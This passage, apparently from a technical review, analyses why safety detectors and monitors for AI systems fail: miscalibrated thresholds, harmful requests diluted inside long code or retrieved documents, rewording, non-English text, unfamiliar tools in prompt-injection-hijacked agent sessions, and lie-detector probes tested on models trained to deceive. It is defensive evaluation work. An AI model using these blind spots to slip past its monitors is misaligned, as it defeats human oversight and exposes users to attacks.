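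AUROC can also fail to show the problem. If the noise raises every score by 1, harmful and harmless answers stay as far apart as before, so AUROC remains 0.998 even though the false-positive rate rises to 9%.

Shifts in scores affect error rates more when the threshold is stricter. At a threshold of 3.64, raising the harmless scores by 1 multiplies false alarms by 30, and lowering the harmful scores by 1 cuts the true-positive rate from 64% to 26%. At a threshold of 2.33, the same rise in harmless scores multiplies false alarms by nine. The exact figures depend on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, and real scores may have more outliers. But companies looking for rare events usually need strict thresholds, so they are especially vulnerable to small shifts.

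### The rules at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built detectors for prompts that ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. The detectors are activation probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. The team chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on several data sets. The weights were 50 for false-positive rates on ordinary traffic, 5 for miss rates on attacks, and 2 for false-positive rates on hard negatives, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.

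One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten extra points of misses. These weights apply to rates, and harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so a single missed attack can still count for far more than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts include 100 attacks. Ten percentage points of misses are then ten attacks, while one point of false alarms is 9,999 harmless prompts. Missing one attack is therefore treated as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, the ratio used in the table. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights give a ratio of only about 100. A company needs some idea of how common attacks are to tell whether such weights reflect its priorities.

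Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the miss rates seemed extremely high. For the type of probe they eventually selected, the change cut the miss rate on short attacks from 17% to 9%, but raised the false alarm rate on ordinary coding prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold using only two of the nine kinds of data in the final test, short ordinary prompts and short attacks. This data had no hard negatives, so the weight of 2 affected the test score but not the threshold. None of its ordinary prompts involved coding, though all of those in the test did. They deliberately made the two sets different to avoid tuning the threshold to the test data, which makes the test more demanding. But anyone who used the same threshold on live traffic would be assuming that error rates on short, non-coding prompts also apply to programmers,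 long documents and multi-turn conversations.

Anthropic instead chooses thresholds that produce a fixed flag rate. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe detectors that stop the company's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They set most thresholds so that a detector flags 0.1% of WildChat, a public set of chats between people and chatbots.

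A flag rate of 0.1% is also a false-positive rate of about 0.1% if almost none of the chats are harmful. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, up to a tenth of the flags could be correct, which would change this estimate only slightly. The bigger assumption is that the harmless chats in WildChat resemble those of Anthropic's own customers. If more of those customers were biologists, the detector would probably flag more of their traffic. The three systems whose thresholds Anthropic set with WildChat refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's live traffic, less than the target.

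This rule uses no harmful examples, so a detector could meet the target and still miss most attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested for misses separately, by paying people to try to get harmful answers past the detectors. They used a different rule for a detector that needs little computing, which screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate detector. They set the first detector's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from earlier tests by their own staff and contractors, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. A high false-positive rate is acceptable at this stage because a false alarm only uses some extra computing. But the harmful examples came from people who were trying to get around the system, and other harmful requests may look different.

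Anthropic's rule is easier to check after launch, because the company can count flags on live traffic without labelling anything. Google DeepMind's rule accounts for misses when choosing the threshold, but its result depends on how well a set of expert-curated attacks represents real ones.

### A threshold set on tokens instead of messages

A threshold can also be wrong because it was miscalculated. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained an activation probe to detect when a language model is being deceptive, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and concluded that the published code had set the threshold incorrectly.

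The probe scores each token, which is a word or part of a word, and averages those scores to score the whole answer. To get a 1% false-positive rate, the developer should set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the harmless answers' average scores. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless answers and used the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Correcting the threshold, with the same probe and test answers, lowered the true-positive rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

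The true-positive rate fell after the correction, so the mistaken threshold must have been too lenient and the real false-positive rate above 1%. This is surprising because averages vary less than single tokens, so one would expect the 99th percentile of tokens to be higher than the 99th percentile of averages, and the mistaken threshold to be too strict.

Differences in answer length could explain this. Suppose 98 harmless answers have 500 tokens each and low scores, while two have ten tokens each and high scores. The two short answers are 2% of the answers but only 0.04% of the tokens. A threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores therefore falls among the scores of the long answers, and the probe wrongly flags both short answers, or 2% of harmless answers instead of the intended 1%.

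The evidence for the mistake is fairly strong, because Cooney and colleagues could only reproduce the published result by copying what the code did. They thank Bilal Chughtai, who co-wrote the original study, for feedback, though this doesn't show that he agrees with the correction. They also note that the original study described the choice of threshold as very unstable, since small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, caused large changes in the true-positive rate.

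Chatbot companies can make a similar mistake with conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one answer in about 2% of harmless 20-answer conversations. A company that blocks a conversation at the first flag should therefore set its threshold using the highest score in each conversation.

Cooney and colleagues also found a case where a correctly computed threshold stopped fitting. They set the thresholds of several lie detectors to flag 1% of answers to Alpaca, a public set of instructions for chatbots. They tested the detectors on models told to lie and on models that had learned to lie through training. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates. Guessing scores 0.5. For a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on the instructed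 models to 0.52 on the trained ones, while AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75.

If the scores followed bell curves with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. So the probe could probably still separate some lies from honest answers, but its threshold was in the wrong place. Another probe also had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars but already reached a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so a new threshold would have helped it much less.

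### Resetting the threshold on live data

A company usually has many live scores but very few live labels, so it may be tempted to recalibrate by moving the threshold until the detector flags the same share of traffic as before. The table shows what happens in four situations if the bell-curve detector starts with a threshold of 2.33 and the company resets the threshold to keep flagging 1% of conversations.

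| What changed in live traffic | Flag rate at the old threshold | New threshold | True-positive rate after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores rose by 1 | 9.2% | 3.33 | 95% |
| Only harmless scores rose by 1 | 9.2% | 3.33 | 75% |
| Only harmful scores fell by 1 | 1.0% | 2.33 | 75% |
| Harmful answers rose from 0.01% to 2% of traffic | 2.9% | 4.00 | 50% |

The reset restores both original error rates if all scores rise by the same amount. If only the harmless scores rise, the company sees the same flag rate and makes the same adjustment, but the detector now misses a quarter of harmful answers instead of a twentieth. No threshold can restore both error rates in this case, because the scores of the two classes overlap more than before.

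If the scores of harmful conversations fall, the company sees no reason to reset the threshold. Alerts per million conversations drop from about 9,997 to 9,977, a change far smaller than the ordinary random variation, while misses rise from 5 to 25.

Resetting the threshold does the most damage when harmful use becomes more common, for example because a group of attackers has discovered the chatbot. Many of the additional alerts are then correct. When the company raises the threshold to remove them, it goes from catching 95% of the harmful answers to catching half, just as their number rises sharply. Abbasi and colleagues tried matching the old alert rate on 200 unlabelled cases. This reduced one detector's false alarms, but another's true-positive rate fell to between 12% and 27%.

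The old flag rate also has to come from traffic in which harmful events were about as common as they are now. The chatbot company's detector flagged 48.5% of its balanced test set, so matching that rate would mean flagging almost half of all conversations.

Labelling a small number of conversations avoids some of these errors. As in the earlier check for false alarms, the company can read the highest-scoring conversations in a random live sample, then set the threshold so that harmless conversations scoring above it make up the intended share of the sample. This is close to what Dugan and colleagues recommend for detectors of AI-written text, and it would keep the company from mistaking an increase in attacks for an increase in false alarms. But it controls only the false-positive rate, so the company still wouldn't know how many harmful conversations the detector misses.

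## Experiments that leave conditions out of the training data

If a deployed detector suddenly raises more false alarms, the company using it often can't tell why, because the users, topics and formats may all have changed at once. To isolate a cause, researchers can train a detector on data that leaves out one condition, such as long documents or a second language, and compare its errors on test data with and without that condition. If the two test sets differ in nothing else, the condition must be responsible for any difference in error rates.

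### Windows and Linux file paths

An early example is a detector of child sexual abuse material that uses file paths (a file's name and the folders that contain it) instead of images. The law restricts who may store the images, but not the paths. In *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020) trained and tested it on about a million paths from 55,312 storage systems, and 29% of the paths were positives. They never split one system's paths between the training and test data. Their best model, a character-level neural network, had a true-positive rate and a precision of 94% each, which at that prevalence imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5%.

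In a revised version of the study, Pereira and colleagues collected harmless paths from public web pages, about 32,000 in the Windows format and 73,000 in the Linux format. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flagged 3% of the Windows paths and 24% of the Linux paths. The training paths seem to be mostly in the Windows format, though Pereira and colleagues don't report how many are not.

Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowered the two rates to 0.5% and 2%. At 2%, a server with a million harmless Linux files would still produce about 20,000 false alarms. Pereira and colleagues expected the detector to keep a good true-positive rate at high thresholds because its AUROC was 0.99, but they didn't report that rate. The format may not explain the whole gap, because people who mention Linux paths on web pages may be writing about different kinds of files from people who mention Windows paths.

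### Short training prompts and very long test prompts

Kramár and colleagues built their test of Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes around conditions that they had left out on purpose. They used nine kinds of data:

| Kind of data | In training | In choosing the threshold | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | Yes | No | Yes |
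| Long ordinary prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised with published methods | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks disguised by a language model | No | No | Yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one of the three columns. The training set had only 3,175 items, of which just 41 were multi-turn attacks. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000, close to Gemini's input limit.

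The team left out long prompts because of the memory and time needed to train on them. A probe reads a list of numbers for every token, so one long prompt can produce a million lists. The full set didn't fit in the training chips' memory, so the team would have had to keep moving data in and out. They also wanted to try thousands of probe designs, which is only practical if each one trains quickly.

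Each long prompt was a short request surrounded by computer code from public repositories. Most of a long attack is therefore harmless code, and its request resembles those in the short attacks. The short and long attacks used different requests, so the comparison isn't perfectly paired, but some of the differences in results were very large.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
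|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima after training | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Maximum probe, 10 heads | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
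| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Sliding-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Probe found by automated search | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The two attention probes in the third and fourth rows have the same design. Adding long prompts to the training data cut misses on long attacks from 87.9% to 1.3%, so the failure came from the training data rather than the design. A test on short prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the two probes missed about the same share of short attacks.

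The experiment can't show what share of attacks on Gemini the first of these probes would miss, because that depends on what share of attacks are long. If 1% of attacks were long, the probe would miss about 11% of all attacks, and if half were long, it would miss about 49%. Kramár and colleagues constructed all the long prompts in the test and don't report how often people send Gemini prompts of this length.

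### How averaging hides a short passage

The linear probe averages its token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. On its own, the request averages 4 and the probe flags it. With 1,800 tokens of harmless code around it, the average is −0.5 and the probe misses it.

The average is −0.9989 for a 900,000-token prompt that contains a harmful request and −1 for a prompt that doesn't. A lower threshold would separate the two only if the averages of harmless prompts varied by less than about 0.001, and the averages of real prompts surely vary more than that.

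An attention probe averages too, but it learns to give some tokens more weight than others. Suppose it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. In a 10,000-token prompt, the 200 harmful tokens then have 95% of the total weight, and the weighted average is about 3.8. In a 900,000-token prompt, the additional ordinary tokens reduce that share to 18%, and the average falls to −0.09, just below the threshold. With a ratio of 10,000, the harmful tokens in the longer prompt would have 69% of the weight, and the average would be about 2.4. Training on long prompts favors such a high ratio much more than training on short ones does.

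In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe raised no false alarms on 812 long ordinary prompts but missed most of the long attacks. This contradicts one passage in their paper, where they describe the probe as flagging too many long prompts.

### How a maximum turns length into false alarms

A probe can avoid dilution by using the highest token score instead of the average. In the example, the harmful request then scores 4 however much code surrounds it. In the Gemini tests, changing only how the probes combined their scores reduced misses on long attacks. The linear probe's miss rate fell from 99.1% to 1.7% when it used the highest value of a running average, and the attention probe's fell from 87.9% to zero when it used maxima. But on long ordinary prompts, the linear probe's false-positive rate rose from 0.5% to 13.5%, and the attention probe's rose from zero to 44%.

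With a maximum, one badly scored token is enough to cause a false alarm, and a longer prompt has more tokens that can go wrong. If each position has an independent chance *e* of scoring above the threshold by mistake, the chance of a false alarm somewhere in *n* positions is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each position has a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 0.1% for 1,000 positions, 1% for 10,000 and 59% for 900,000. The same arithmetic applies to the 20-answer conversations that a company blocks at the first flag, but here there are far more chances. The 59% is only an illustration, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores and a real prompt therefore has fewer independent chances than tokens.

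Keeping the false-positive rate at 1% across 900,000 independent positions requires an error rate of about one in 90 million per position. A threshold chosen on short prompts can't guarantee this. Kramár and colleagues had 8,283 short ordinary prompts for choosing thresholds. If each had 1,000 tokens, they would contain about eight million positions, too few to expect even one error at that rate.

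Some of the probes have several "heads". Each head scores the tokens in its own way, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 is on average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above it. Each head's highest score therefore rises slowly as a harmless prompt gets longer, and a probe with more heads adds up more of these increases. This may be why the 20-head probe flagged 82.1% of long ordinary prompts and the 10-head probe only 7.8%. However, results for this type of probe also varied widely with the random numbers used to start training.

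Here too, the effect in use depends on how common long prompts are. The 20-head probe's overall false-positive rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.2% if one harmless prompt in 1,000 were this long, but to more than 5% if one in 20 were.

### What the remedies cost

Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The sliding-window probe gets a similar result from short training data. It takes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. A single stray token shares each window with nine others, while a harmful request of 200 tokens fills many windows completely. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long ordinary prompts.

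Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, it produced a probe that missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long ordinary prompts. The team trained the probe's weights only on short prompts but used some long ones to score the candidate designs. They likewise developed the window method after learning how maxima behaved on long inputs. So the results show that a developer who knows about a missing condition can design for it without training on it, which is easier than handling a condition nobody has thought of.

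The team's other remedy was a cascade, which passes uncertain cases to a language model. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. One cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The lowest error came from passing about 8% of prompts to Flash.

A cascade can't catch an attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. In the averaging example, a long attack scores −0.9989 and a harmless prompt scores −1, so to catch the attack the company would have to send nearly everything to the language model. Language models can also fail on long inputs. Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 13.4%, and the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55.4%.

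The error bars are too wide to rank the remedies. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on the data for choosing thresholds. When they simulated repeating this process, the sliding-window probe beat the ordinary attention probe more than 99% of the time but the AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. They warn that most versions of the cascade have overlapping error bars.

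It is also unclear how many long attacks the study tested. Its appendix gives 1,718 in one place and, in another, only 436 after the team removed those that overlapped with the training data. Nearly all the published miss rates, however, correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 231. If the total was 231, the sliding-window probe missed seven, and its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. The 1.3% for the probe trained on long prompts doesn't fit 231, so it may come from a different selection of attacks. None of this casts doubt on the original failure, since the ordinary attention probe missed about 203 of the 231.

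The probes that solved the length problem still missed other kinds of attacks. The sliding-window probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised. The attention probe trained on long prompts missed 29% and 36%, respectively.

### Is the problem length or dilution?

Adding harmless text to a harmful prompt makes the input longer and the harmful part a smaller share of it. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these two changes in an experiment on guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They tested 13 models, two of them in both a strict and a lenient mode, making 15 detectors in all. They took labelled texts from 17 public test sets and put each one inside Wikipedia text, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words.

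The true-positive rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest to the longest inputs. One detector's rate fell from 84% to 69%, and another's from 86% to 0.1%. False-positive rates fell by about one point on average. They rose for only four models, which sometimes gave no readable verdict on long inputs, and Chen and colleagues counted those cases as errors. The other 11 detectors flagged fewer harmless texts on the longest inputs than on the shortest. A company that watched only its alerts would probably mistake this drop in false alarms for an improvement.

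Chen and colleagues then made a second set of inputs by repeating each harmful text until it filled the required length, with no other text to dilute it. The average true-positive rate fell from 85% to 68% on these inputs, whereas it fell from 76% to 25% when they used Wikipedia text as filler. Dilution therefore lowers the rate considerably more than length alone does.

They also tried to reverse the failure in six of the models. When they hid the filler and left only the harmful passage visible, the average true-positive rate rose from 48% to 70%. When they instead kept the same amount of random filler, it fell to 24%, so shortening the input was not enough by itself.

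The main remedy in *LongGuard* is to cut the input into chunks of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately, and flag the whole input if the detector flags any chunk. On the Wikipedia inputs, this raised the six models' average F1 score, which combines precision and the true-positive rate, from 65 to 82 out of 100, but it requires more computing. Sharpening the models' attention to passages that stand out takes less computing than chunking and raised the score to 76.

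Flagging an input whenever any one chunk is flagged also amounts to taking a maximum, so it has the same weakness as before. An input of 32,768 words has 64 chunks of 512 words. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag 47% of harmless inputs of this length. The Wikipedia test could hardly reveal this problem, because Chen and colleagues had removed every passage flagged by any of several guard models. Removing those passages kept harmful material out of the filler, which was sensible for measuring misses, but it also made false alarms on the filler unusually rare.

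When they repeated the experiment with other filler, the true-positive rate fell again, by 41 points in real chatbot conversations, 35 in computer code and 33 in Chinese text. Chunking improved the F1 score in all three. But about half of the texts in these samples were harmful, so a score of 71 in the conversation test is a poor guide to precision where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

### Retrieved documents

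Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A detector that checks the combined text may not have been trained on that format. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five detectors on 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Adding the passages changed the verdict for 10.9% of the questions on average (range 3% to 24%). In 72% of these cases, the original verdict had been correct. The average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

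The verdict changed for about 14% of 1,569 harmless questions, but only a third of those changes were from right to wrong, so the false-positive rate fell. The questions were hard negatives, taken from test sets designed to resemble harmful requests. She and colleagues call this a bias towards "safe" in the presence of harmless text. It resembles the case in which all scores shift together and moving the threshold can restore both error rates. They recorded only verdicts, not scores, so their results don't show whether a lower threshold would have helped.

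Most of the changes in verdict appeared with a single document, and She and colleagues doubt that length is the main cause. This may still be consistent with *LongGuard*, where misses kept increasing as filler was added, because one document of at least 1,000 characters is already much longer than a typical question and so dilutes it heavily. For two of the five detectors, the share of changes that went from right to wrong also grew as the number of documents rose from one to ten, in one case from 55% to 95%.

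Neither of the remedies tested helped much. Telling the detectors to ignore the documents reduced the number of changed verdicts in several cases, but for four of the five detectors it increased the share of changes that were for the worse. Letting one model reason for longer lowered its rate of changed verdicts by only half a percentage point.

### Wording and language

Rewording a text can reverse a guard model's verdict even when the text's meaning stays the same. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports how often this happened with six models. Of the texts that a model had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75% received the opposite verdict after rewording. Several of these percentages are round numbers, such as 50, 60 and 75, which suggests that some of the groups contained very few texts.

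Reversals were much rarer for texts that a model had confidently rated safe, at between 0.06% and 0.8%. But even these low rates matter a great deal at the prevalence the chatbot company faces. At these rates, rewording a million harmless conversations in the same way would produce 600 to 8,000 new alerts, compared with at most 100 real cases.

Tests in English can also make detectors look better than they are. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test set based on safety policies for African languages, every model family scored highest in English, where the best F1 score was 98.6 out of 100. The study calls the English results a "deceptive ceiling".

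*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a detector whose developers checked it throughout development on about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. When a version missed fewer harmful texts in English but raised more false alarms across the 17 languages, they changed the mix of training data. Both the multilingual training data and this test set are translations of English data. Because translation keeps the content the same, it helps isolate the effect of language, but it can't show how well the detector handles the questions that Hindi or Polish speakers actually ask.

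## Experiments that test a detector on data from another source

Leaving one condition out of the training data can show how that condition affects a detector, but the data a detector is used on usually differ from its training data in many ways at once. Researchers can imitate this by training a detector on one collection and testing it on another that different people built. The results are harder to explain, because the topics, formats, labels and difficulty of the cases may all have changed. But such a test can reveal that a detector relies on quirks of how its training data were produced. Testing on more data from the same source can't reveal this, because those data have the same quirks.

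### Two collections of hijacked agents

Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's finished session and flag signs that an attacker has hijacked the agent. The attacker hides instructions in the text that a tool, such as email or a web browser, returns to the agent.

Most of the training used AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 session records that a language model wrote. The agent is hijacked in 5,536 of them. The rest are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 failed attacks. The other collection, AgentDojo, contains recordings of five commercial language models doing test tasks with office, travel, banking and messaging tools. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 hijacked and 392 harmless sessions from it. Only seven of its 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift.

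They trained five main detectors:

- The behaviour detector uses ten figures that don't name any tool, such as the number of calls and the average length of the text that tools return.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence detector is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order, along with the ten figures.
- The embedding detector uses a ready-made language encoder to turn the text of each step into a list of numbers.
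- The text detector counts words and word pairs in the whole record.

Every threshold came from the training data, usually the score that flags 80% of the training attacks, and stayed fixed in all later tests.

### Rare attacks from a familiar source

The combined detector, the simple one described earlier, had an AUROC of 0.879 on new AgentDrift records. At a 2% attack rate, it raised about 12 false alarms for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. That figure assumes that 27% of the negatives are hard. Precision would be 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% if all were hard. Having only hard negatives would therefore lower precision as much as halving the attack rate to 1%. A company that knew its attack rate exactly could still misjudge precision by a factor of three if it didn't know what share of its negatives were hard.

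The sequence, embedding and text detectors ranked these records better. The sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 24% at the same attack rate, although it caught 68% of attacks instead of the intended 80%. The text detector had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 negatives. Allowing for the size of that sample, its precision would be at least 77%. A developer who stopped testing here would probably choose the text detector.

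### Tools that were missing from the training data

A common way to make a test stricter is to keep whole tasks out of the training data. Abbasi and colleagues tried this and found no detectable change in AUROC, but the new tasks used the same tools as the old ones. They then hid the names of randomly chosen tools in the test records and measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls showing a tool name that also appeared in the training data.

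The behaviour detector ignores tool names, so its AUROC stayed at 0.830. The combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.879 at full coverage to 0.825 at 48% coverage and 0.787 at zero. The sequence detector's fell from 0.936 at full coverage to 0.674 at zero. The sequence detector was therefore the best of the three at full coverage and the behaviour detector the worst, but the order was reversed at zero coverage, with the crossover at roughly half coverage. The thresholds also failed at zero coverage, where the false-positive rate was 65.7% for the combined detector and 73.7% for the sequence detector.

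For the combined detector, the cause is how it represents unfamiliar tools. Before training, the software rescales each tool count by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. If agents call a tool twice per session on average, with a standard deviation of one, a session without that tool gets the value −2. A session that uses only new tools gets a negative value for every known tool, so the detector treats it as if the agent had used every familiar tool unusually little. In AgentDrift, this happened to look like an attack. When Abbasi and colleagues kept one field of work, such as banking, and all its tools out of training, the effect multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every session in that field.

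Multiplying all the odds by the same amount makes the threshold wrong but can't change the ranking. The ranking got worse because the detector had only the ten behaviour figures left to separate the sessions, and it had learned to weigh them alongside the tool counts, whereas the behaviour detector had learned to use them on their own.

The sequence detector replaces any tool absent from its training data with a single "unknown" symbol. Because this symbol never appeared in training, the detector never learned how to score it. At test time, the symbol greatly raised the scores of harmless sessions.

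To remedy this, Abbasi and colleagues retrained the sequence detector while replacing each tool name with the "unknown" symbol 20% of the time, a form of dropout, so that it would learn to judge sessions with some names missing. Its false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794 at zero coverage. At full coverage it did no worse than before. Developers can use this method without examples of the new tools, but they need to expect that new tools will appear.

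Dropout doesn't solve every threshold problem. The embedding detector has no untrained symbol, since its encoder can read the name of any tool. When Abbasi and colleagues left each of the five fields out of training in turn, the detector's AUROC on the omitted field stayed above 0.90. But the same threshold was too low in three of the fields, where the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%, and too high in the other two, where the true-positive rate fell to 62% and 35%.

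The reversal may be less common elsewhere. The five fields in AgentDrift share no tools, which is an extreme case, and a similar experiment within AgentDojo didn't consistently reproduce the reversal.

### From one collection to the other

When Abbasi and colleagues tested the AgentDrift detectors on AgentDojo, none ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones more often than chance.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
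|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

*All figures are AUROC.*

The last column is an important control. If detectors trained on AgentDojo had also failed, these methods probably couldn't recognise hijacking there at all. Most of them succeeded, even when tested on tasks that weren't in their training data. The behaviour detector is a partial exception, since its ten figures were only moderately useful on AgentDojo.

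At its original threshold, the combined detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless AgentDojo sessions and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so it worked about as well as choosing sessions at random. A company watching only the alerts would still see a plausible number of them. The text detector flagged nothing in AgentDojo, and a company might easily conclude that there had been no attacks.

The experiment doesn't show which difference between the collections caused the failure, because they differed in their tools, tasks, attack wording and how their records were produced. Their labels also differed, because for one family of attacks AgentDojo counts a session as hijacked whenever the agent fails to finish the user's task. The AUROCs also depended on the choice of negatives, rising to between 0.57 and 0.65 when Abbasi and colleagues added 4,987 failed attacks to the harmless AgentDojo sessions.

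### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates the classes in one data set but has little to do with the harmful event. AgentDrift's language model seems to have used a different template for each kind of session. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training records but in fewer than 5% of the hijacked ones, so the text detector learned to treat its absence as a sign of attack. Removing all the digits barely changed the detector's AUROC, because many other words in the templates carried the same information. A developer who finds and deletes one shortcut may therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't use shortcuts.

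AgentDojo also allows a shortcut, because its attacks reuse a few fixed phrases. At least one of five such phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only searches for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 95% of the failed attacks, so the rule detects attempted hijackings, whether or not they succeed. The text detector probably reaches its AUROC of 0.996 within AgentDojo in much the same way.

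Even the behaviour detector, which reads no text, depended heavily on how the data were made. It gave the most weight to the average length of the text that tools returned. This text was shorter in hijacked sessions in AgentDrift but slightly longer in hijacked sessions in AgentDojo, so the strongest clue the detector learned in training was misleading on AgentDojo.

### A monitor trained on neither collection

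One detector, AlignmentCheck, worked on both collections. Meta released it as part of a security toolkit. It instructs a language model to read the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and to judge whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. The model doesn't see the text that tools return, so it can't search for attack phrases there. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, its AUROC was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and 0.934 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, far above those of the detectors trained on AgentDrift. The researchers had registered their predictions about AlignmentCheck before running it, whereas they had already seen earlier versions of most of their other results.

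This suggests that hijacking attempts in both collections share some features, and that the other detectors missed these features because they were trained on one collection. But Meta had evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo and may have refined them with it in mind, so the result could overstate how well they work.

A good ranking didn't make the alerts usable. The monitor's released rule flags a session if the language model objects to any step:

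| Language model and collection | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

With Llama, more than nine in ten alerts would be false on either collection. With Claude, there would be about two false alarms for each true one on AgentDojo and about 18 on AgentDrift. This difference may arise partly because AgentDrift's negatives include hard ones, while AgentDojo's are sessions in which nobody attempted an attack. A company considering the monitor cannot tell from these figures which collection its own sessions resemble more.

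Failure on a second curated set is strong evidence that a detector is fragile, because it shows that the error rates depend on the source of the data. Success is much weaker evidence that the detector is fit for use, because the company's data are a third source, with a mix of negatives that neither set was designed to match. Failure can also exaggerate the risk to a particular user. A company whose agents use only the tools in the training data might never encounter the shift that made the combined detector fail.

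### Poisoned documents

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) looked for shortcuts in tests of another kind of detector. Chatbots that search a document collection can retrieve false documents that an attacker planted there, and filters are meant to remove these before the chatbot reads them. The study compared ten filters on general, medical, financial and legal documents, with only 40 test questions for each subject.

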